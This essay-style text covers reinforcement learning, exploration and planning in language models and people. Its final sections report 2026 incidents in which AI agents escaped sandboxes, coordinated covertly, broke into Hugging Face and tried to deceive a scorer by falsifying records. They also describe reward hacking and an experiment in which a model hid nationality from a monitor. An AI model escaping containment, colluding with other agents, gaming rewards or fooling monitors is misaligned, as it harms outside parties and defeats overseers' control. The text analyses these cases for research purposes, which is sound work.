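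Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved a problem that exceeded the length limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits.

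The grammar experiment is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a language model can practically do. Its results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements because the conditions were different. The experiment's hard problems were designed so that old methods would fail, and easier problems led up to them. In ordinary mathematics training, a model can often earn more reward by using a familiar method more reliably.

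### The tokens that carry the improvement

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a response where training makes the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write new solutions, but used the trained model's token at the occasional points where the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

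The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, a gain equal to 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait", a word that often precedes a check, made the base model worse. The trained model had apparently learned when to check its work, which the rules could not reproduce.

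Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 percent still means that roughly 250 tokens per solution came from the trained model. Most of these were ordinary changes of wording. The experiment shows that the base model can write nearly all of a solution if something else guides it at the right moments. Whether the base model would have found those moments unaided remains untested, because the trained model was consulted at every token.

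The mixed model also solved more problems than the trained model when both had many attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the mixed model's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, while its lead over the base model was just short of significance. A trained model can therefore make useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256. Pass@k measures the whole policy, including any loss of variety, and Zhang and colleagues' method partly separates the useful choices from that loss.

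### How coverage limits exploration

In these experiments, the outcome depended heavily on what the model could already do when reinforcement learning began. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this dependence into a theorem. They define the coverage coefficient as

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π₀ is the base model, and π* is the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π* almost always gives a response that the base model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million. C is roughly the number of responses a learner must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. Kakade and Langford's bound contained the same kind of ratio, but for states instead of responses.

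Learning has two costs in this analysis: generating responses and checking their rewards. An earlier algorithm could keep the number of reward checks low even with poor coverage, by deliberately seeking unfamiliar responses. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm in their framework can do the same for generation. In the worst case the model must generate about C responses, unless the learner checks a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. (The penalty also limits how large C can be, because a strong penalty makes very rare responses not worth pursuing.)

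In the proof, one hidden response earns a high reward. To find it, the learner must either keep sampling from the base model until the response appears or blindly try parameter settings until one makes it likely. The number of settings it must try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes reasonably close to this limit. It generates many responses from the base model but checks the reward only for those that differ enough from responses it has already checked. It uses those rewards to estimate the rewards of other responses, then uses the estimates to filter further samples. The number of responses it generates still grows with C, but the number of reward checks does not.

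Coverage can be much better for single steps than for whole responses. Suppose a correct response needs fifty choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. For the whole response, C is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion. For each choice, it is only 2. Foster and colleagues proved that a learner can depend on the smaller ratio if it can return to a partly written response and explore from there, and the problem meets further mathematical conditions. Go-Explore gained its advantage on Atari games in a similar way.

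The theorem covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. In a full network, training on one problem can change the features and improve performance on another, as it did in the grammar experiment. The bound therefore describes training on an isolated hard problem better than training on a well-chosen series of problems.

### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning can reduce coverage during training. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30 percent of the time and by another 3 percent, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the same reward, but the softmax gradient raises the score of the common one ten times as fast. The rarer method may almost disappear, even if it is the only one that works on some later problem.

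Zhang and colleagues measured how much variety their model lost during training. In 16 responses to the same problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model wrote 3.2. The average number of different final answers fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

Researchers often track this loss by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Huang and colleagues found that during ordinary GRPO training, entropy fell, accuracy stopped improving, and performance eventually collapsed. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning, had become much rarer where the model used to give them a small probability.

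A bonus for randomness had helped in Mei and colleagues' small problems, but it made the collapse come sooner in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, and the bonus also encouraged irrelevant ones such as "cost" and "fine". In Yue and colleagues' tests, raising the randomness of a trained model didn't restore its coverage. Wu and colleagues found that some models' individual tokens became more random while their final answers became less varied. Entropy per token is therefore a poor measure of how many different solutions a model will try.

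### Remedies tested by late 2026

Huang and colleagues protected low-probability tokens that were still plausible, which usually meant at least 2 percent as likely as the model's first choice. When such a token appears in a response with below-average reward, a penalty keeps training from eliminating it. With this change, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. The method preserves options that the base model already had, but does nothing for problems where every attempt fails.

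Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 10 problems it could barely solve and 10 just beyond its ability. Next, they trained it with GRPO on problems chosen to include enough successes. They ran the whole cycle three times.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is the strongest result among the remedies because it measures coverage directly. But some of the new solutions came from the teacher, so the result is not evidence that GRPO would have found them alone. It does suggest that a few dozen examples can be enough to let a model learn a problem by following the reward gradient.

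In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the teacher with a copy of the model that is shown the correct answer and asked to reason its way there. Explaining a known answer is easier than finding it, so the copy often produces sound reasoning for problems that the model can't yet solve. With this reasoning in its context, the copy then predicts each next token in the model's own attempts, and the model learns to match those predictions without seeing the answer.

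An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method for ten hours scored 82.9 percent on chemistry questions, compared with 73.9 percent with an improved version of GRPO. The advantage was only 0.6 to 2.3 points in biology, physics, materials science and tool use. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't measure whether the model still gives varied answers. The method also needs the correct answer to every training problem, so it suits problems that people have already solved but not the search for a plan whose outcome nobody knows.

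## Planning by people and by trained models

A learner can come to carry out a long plan in two ways. Training can reward parts of the plan until the learner performs them all in sequence, as the twelve item rewards did for DreamerV3 in Minecraft. The learner can also work out the plan before acting, by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and choosing one. A learner that plans this way may carry out the whole sequence correctly on its first attempt, so it matters whether following the reward gradient can produce such a learner.

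Planning requires some knowledge of what each action does and some way to recognise a good result, and it can also require an enormous amount of searching. With four options at each of 20 steps, a planner faces about 1.1 trillion sequences. If it knows three intermediate goals that divide the route into four stretches of five steps, it has to consider at most 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 sequences. Much of the skill in planning therefore lies in choosing intermediate goals.

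### What people bring to a new game

People often know what to aim for before they start. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this helps. They built a small game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, using ladders and avoiding spikes and a monster. The only reward came at the door, and the researchers told players nothing about the goal. They then changed the game's appearance or controls without changing its layout or its shortest solution. A new group of 120 people played each version.

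| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures make empty space look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
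| Plain blocks, hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because they no longer had reason to think one object opened the other. Players could still aim for blocks that stood out from the background, but adding decoys removed that clue, and the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Dubey and colleagues concluded that knowing distinct objects are worth investigating may help people more than knowing what the objects are.

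With all the visual cues hidden, people moved almost at random and visited nine times as many different positions as in the original game. Many gave up even though the researchers raised the pay, and some said they could finish only by memorising the game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a program. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when new textures hid the meaning of the objects. A program with a curiosity bonus took about 4 million actions in both cases. A standard policy gradient method without the bonus did not come close to finishing in 10 million. The program with the bonus took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Its neural network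 treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen, so, like people, it started with a useful assumption.

Even with the new textures, the program needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. Some of people's advantage came from knowledge that the textures did not hide, but people may also learn differently. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues compared people with deep reinforcement learning programs on Atari games. People learned orders of magnitude faster, even at matched levels of play, according to *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025).

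Tsividis and colleagues proposed in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) that a player quickly forms a theory of the game, such as "touching the red things kills me", and uses it to plan and to decide what to test next. Their program EMPA works this way, and it learned 90 simple video games about as efficiently as people did. But EMPA started with a built-in vocabulary of objects and the ways they can interact, so it did not have to discover that the world contains objects.

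### How far ahead people look

People reach distant goals without searching very deeply. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the same game.

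Nobody can observe planning directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a computer model to people's moves in a board game. The model scores a position by its patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It explores the most promising continuations first, drops those that look much worse, and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model until its moves resembled a particular player's, then measured how far ahead it searched. The model also predicted how long people thought and where they looked on the board. More skilled players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in data from a mobile version of the game.

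The search depths were still modest. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a reconstruction of this model that looks about five moves ahead, based on the average amount of search estimated from experienced players. For people who have just learned a game's rules, the paper proposes a model with an even shallower search, in which a player imagines a few quick, goal-directed moves.

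People also adjust how far ahead they plan. In the puzzles of *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, players traced a path through a grid to collect gems and could not visit any point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where players had to plan between two and eight gems ahead. The nearest gem is a tempting local improvement, much like the reward for quitting in the ten-step chain. People tended to choose a first plan just deep enough for the puzzle.

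A search five moves deep could not find a plan with thousands of steps. People make these plans by searching over larger units, such as "get the key", and working out the details of each one when they reach it. Most of those units come from earlier experience or from other people.

### Where people get stuck

People who plan ahead can still get stuck in something like a local optimum. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) taught participants which moves connected a small set of states and how much each move won or lost. The participants then had to plan sequences of moves that earned as much as possible. When evaluating a sequence, they tended to stop at a large loss without considering what came after it.

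Suppose one route brings a loss of 70 and then a gain of 140, while another brings a loss of 20 and then a gain of 20. The first route earns 70 overall and the second earns nothing, but someone who stops thinking ahead at the loss of 70 will choose the second. Huys and colleagues found that people kept stopping at large losses even when this greatly reduced their earnings. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, did not fully explain the habit. The researchers describe it as a reflex set off by the loss, not a calculated way to save effort.

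People need some shortcut of this kind because nobody can examine every branch, and a route that begins badly often ends badly too. But the shortcut rules out plans whose early steps bring losses. A gradient learner also neglects such plans, but it does so because it hardly ever samples the later reward, whereas the people in this experiment knew where that reward was and could have added it up.

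People who have learned a method that works can also miss a better one. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. To get 100 units from jars holding 21, 127 and 3, for example, a person can fill the second jar, pour off enough to fill the first jar once, and then fill the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with this same solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20 units. The practised method still works, but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people who had not practised it nearly always found the short one.

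Luchins also set a problem that the practised method could not solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The answer is again to fill the first jar and pour off 3, but many of the practised group failed to find it. Their extra experience with water jars made them do worse than the others. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect on a language model when repeated success with one method makes the alternatives too rare to sample.

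Dubey and colleagues produced the same effect with knowledge that people brought from outside the game. In one small game, a robot and a princess stood on a platform with hidden rewards in the space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Search by trained models

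A language model can search at run time by writing out an approach, following it, checking the result and trying another if something is wrong. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the text so far serves as its memory of what it has tried. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers strengthens this habit whenever it leads to a correct result, whatever the problem. A program outside the model can also run many attempts and keep the best.

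*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a search of this kind with further training on the problem being solved. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Like AlphaZero, it uses a neural network with a tree search and trains the network on what the search finds. Its main training used millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean.

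Some problems were still too hard after this training. For these, AlphaProof makes its own practice material:

1. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the problem, including special cases, simpler versions and more general ones.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove the variants, and Lean checks its proofs.
3. The network trains on the successful proofs, which makes it better at steps that are useful for this family of problems.
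4. AlphaProof keeps attempting harder variants and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

The fifty-step chain shows why this can help. At p = 0.62, the agent finishes the whole chain once in 24 billion episodes, but would finish a five-step version about once in 11. If practice on short versions raised p to 0.90, it would finish the full chain once in 194, and the same problem would no longer be a distant plan for this agent. AlphaProof in effect generates Minsky's graded series of problems for a single target. The variants must share some steps with the original, because practice on a variant that is easy for an unrelated reason doesn't help solve the original.

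At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed days of computing for problems that contestants had to solve in hours. The result has elements of both training and planning. AlphaProof followed a gradient to a proof it could not find before, but it did so by generating nearer goals, and a search found the proofs it learned from.

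### What a proof checker adds

Lean makes very long proofs practical because it catches errors as they occur. If an author made one mistake per 100,000 lines, a proof of a million lines would contain ten mistakes on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000. With Lean, the author can repair each line that fails, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Go-Explore's archive gave it the same advantage by letting the agent return to states it had already reached and explore from there.

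But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it leads toward the theorem. AlphaProof could take valid steps forever without getting any closer, so it still depends on its network to pick out promising ones.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They then estimated each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour.

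Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

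If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a horizon of 27 hours would mean getting through each hour about 97.5 percent of the time. Real agents do not fail at such a steady rate, and they can often notice and correct their mistakes. A 27-hour task also need not require planning 27 hours ahead. A programmer can test the code after every change, which breaks the task into short stretches with feedback at the end of each. A time horizon therefore measures how long a task a model can complete, but not how far ahead it can plan without feedback.

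The growth rate of the time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human times, which come from few attempts and sometimes from estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

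Horizons also look much shorter on companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures like these with forecasts that convert models' general benchmark scores into METR horizons. At a success rate of 80 percent, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios depend on the conversion as well as on METR's method, and the companies chose their tasks differently. Even so, the ratios are a reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means an agent can do 27 hours of ordinary work alone.

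### Tasks without an automatic check

Models may do so well at proofs and programs because a computer can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. A stronger claim would be that models plan well only where answers can be checked.

There are two reasons to expect a difference. First, developers need a reward to train on, and an automatic check easily provides one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Second, an agent can use the check during the task to learn when to abandon an approach.

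*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each question and write a paper. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

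The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and got negative results, which they presented as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

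This looks like a planner stuck at a local optimum, but a lack of feedback doesn't fully explain it. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, none of the reviews recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents therefore had a fairly good signal that their approach was failing, but they responded by adding caveats to what they had already written instead of starting again. Luchins's subjects also kept to a familiar method, but their method gave the right answer on most of the problems.

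The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result does not depend on one model. Both models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

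In METR's November tests, models also did poorly on tasks that are hard to score. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

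A checkable answer doesn't guarantee success either. In the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, agents handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Programming is the standard example of work that a computer can check, so something else must make those tasks hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work between agents and people slightly differently. It reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

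The stronger claim is therefore wrong as stated, but the gap is real. Models do best when the goal is already defined and they can quickly find out whether a step worked. They do worse when they have to decide what counts as success, or when they must give up an approach that partly works. Getting out of a sandbox is mostly the easier kind of task. A command sent to an outside computer usually either gets a response or returns an error, so an agent looking for a way out would not need much judgement to know whether it had found one.

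## Agents that left their sandboxes in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI later searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour, so the case offers evidence about what the reward gradient had taught the agents and what they worked out for themselves.

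### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI switched off the safeguards in its released products to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, which was meant to keep the agent from contacting other agents or the internet.

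OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

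OpenAI had received warnings. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents working on ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it, repaired the flaw and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The agents found another way through within days. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.

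### The September recurrence and other cases

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced stronger controls on August 18. On September 20, an agent working on an information-search task got around the new network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models while it fixed the gap. The damage was far smaller than in July, but an agent had again responded to a restriction by looking for a way past it.

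Other developers have reported similar behaviour. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A team affiliated with Alibaba had earlier reported that an agent being trained with reinforcement learning used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks required it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

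### Shortcuts that earned reward in training

Under the heading "Lessons for Alignment", OpenAI lists faults in its own training tasks among the causes. The company trains models on a huge number of tasks, and some of them break. In May, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. After trying for a long time to find a solution, it tried to force its way to the files. It failed, but similar attempts by other agents succeeded and earned reward.

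OpenAI describes two agents that left their sandboxes. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. It found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted that as its own work. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website with a particular time stamp, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. Both agents received a positive reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

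An agent can learn this lesson especially strongly from a task with no legitimate solution, because GRPO reinforces a success more when the other attempts in its group fail. If one attempt in 16 succeeds by cheating, its advantage is almost four times as large as that of a success on a task that half the attempts solve. An attempt that stops and reports that the task is impossible counts as a failure, so training makes such reports less likely.

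OpenAI then used its models' written reasoning to look for such behaviour across past training runs. In a run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Cheating also rose, but most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. In rare cases agents also found improvised ways to contact one another, and training reinforced this too. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training with an official tool for teamwork, where working with other agents helps. The rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but agents increasingly used them to share data they weren't supposed to share.

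This is good evidence that the behaviour earned reward and became more common, but weaker evidence that the reward caused the increase. The models were also getting better at attacking software, so more of their attempts would have worked anyway. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this part of the account, because the company and the outside investigators agreed to leave the effects of training out of the investigation.

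### Unsolvable tasks and long attempts

ExploitGym reproduced the conditions in which this behaviour had worked. Its 898 tasks include 198 (22 percent) that no model has ever answered correctly in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

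Agents with higher reasoning effort, meaning they could generate more text while working on their task, were also more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. These included agents that OpenAI allowed to generate far more text than its products do.

Agents running on the same trained model can behave very differently depending on how long they keep looking. Extra time gives any tendency more chances to appear, even if the agent has no better plan. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of looking outside its task in each hour, about 5 percent of agents would have done so after 5 hours and 38 percent after 48. The extra chances come from running the agents longer, so the difference requires no further training.

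### A plan that training had not rewarded

An evaluation doesn't train the model, so the gradient could not reinforce the agents' actions in July as they happened. The transcripts show the agents putting the plan together as they went.

Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to one agent. After seven hours, it had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It had also noticed other agents using the same internal service, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. Together they worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without attacking the target program.

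The agents didn't stop there, because they had concluded from the benchmark's research paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they expected it to fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore started looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including falsifying the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked.

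The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The attack on Hugging Face took hundreds of agents days of work and could not have raised their scores. Even if this had been a training run, the attack would have earned no more reward than submitting the flag, so the gradient would not have favored it.

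The plan depended on a mistaken belief that the agents formed during the evaluation, so it can't have been a habit that reward had built up step by step. It looks much more like the agents were searching at run time for a way to reach a goal, and were wrong about what would achieve it. This fits Christiano's expectation that trained agents will work out what the grader wants, though these agents misjudged it.

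The table compares what training had reinforced with what happened in July.

| Behaviour | During training | In the July evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the environment when a task stalls | Sometimes earned reward and became more common | Led agents to the shared service |
| Getting an answer without doing the task | Sometimes earned reward and became more common | Gave agents a way to calculate any flag |
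| Contacting other agents by improvised means | Rare, but reinforced | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
| Breaking into a company to study a scorer | No known reward | About 700 agents took part |

The division is less clear than it looks in the table, because the research model had been in training while an earlier message board existed and while some agents had unauthorised access to the internet. In May, an agent in training used somebody else's account to search Hugging Face for a missing file, though it is unclear whether that earned any reward. The agents in July were therefore in a partly familiar situation, and the escape doesn't meet the strictest test set out earlier, which requires agents to leave an unfamiliar environment by a route that training never rewarded.

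The two accounts also disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, found that they were mostly looking for information about the scorer. The investigators quote many passages of reasoning that support their reading, but they had too much text to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

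### Progress that outlived each agent

The message board saved these agents' partial progress, as Go-Explore's archive saved its progress on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent in a sandbox normally loses everything it has learned when its run ends, but in July an agent could post what it had found and others could start from there.

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. Later, one agent found a first weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another confirmed it and posted instructions, and hundreds used it to look for deeper access. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones, even with a very long run.

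Some of this progress came from agents that risked failing their tasks to learn how the scorer worked. They ran the experiments near the end of their budgets and arranged for the results to reach the board after they had stopped running. Other agents pressed reluctant ones to run these experiments. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their attempts, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

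Training that rewards each agent for its own result would discourage this kind of sacrifice, because the agent making the sacrifice fails. The behaviour probably carried over from training in which agents worked together on a shared task. One researcher suggested this to Wijk and colleagues, but they did not investigate it. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

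### Multi-step reward hacking under controlled conditions

The July incident can't show what the same model would have done with different training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on a much smaller scale in *MONA*. They studied multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that come after it. At step t, the agent learns to maximise

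rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor. An early step that earns nothing can therefore be reinforced by a reward it makes possible later. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the agent maximises only

rₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps, but only if they look useful to the overseer.

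In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned up to 1 for tests that were valid and correct, and up to 1 for the share of tests that its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which even a bad program could pass. Its measured reward went up while its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that it would have something to learn.)

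Both cases used the same training signal and differed only in that ordinary training let the reward for the program reinforce the choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both models tried the trick during training. The model trained with MONA therefore still sampled the plan, but MONA kept the gradient from reinforcing it.

In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, which the monitor failed to detect.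 When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

This experiment also shows how following the reward gradient can lead to a coordinated plan. Early in training, the model used a simpler hack that needed little coordination between the rewriting step and the decision. It later found a better hack in which the two steps depended on each other. Because the simpler hack was already earning reward, the coordinated one was not a distant plan by the time the model learned it.

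The third experiment used a two-block version of Armstrong's block-pushing robot. With a short optimisation horizon and good approval, the robot pushed in one block as intended. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera and pushed in both. Like Armstrong, the researchers calculated these policies from full knowledge of the grid, so the result doesn't show that a robot would learn to block the camera by trial and error.

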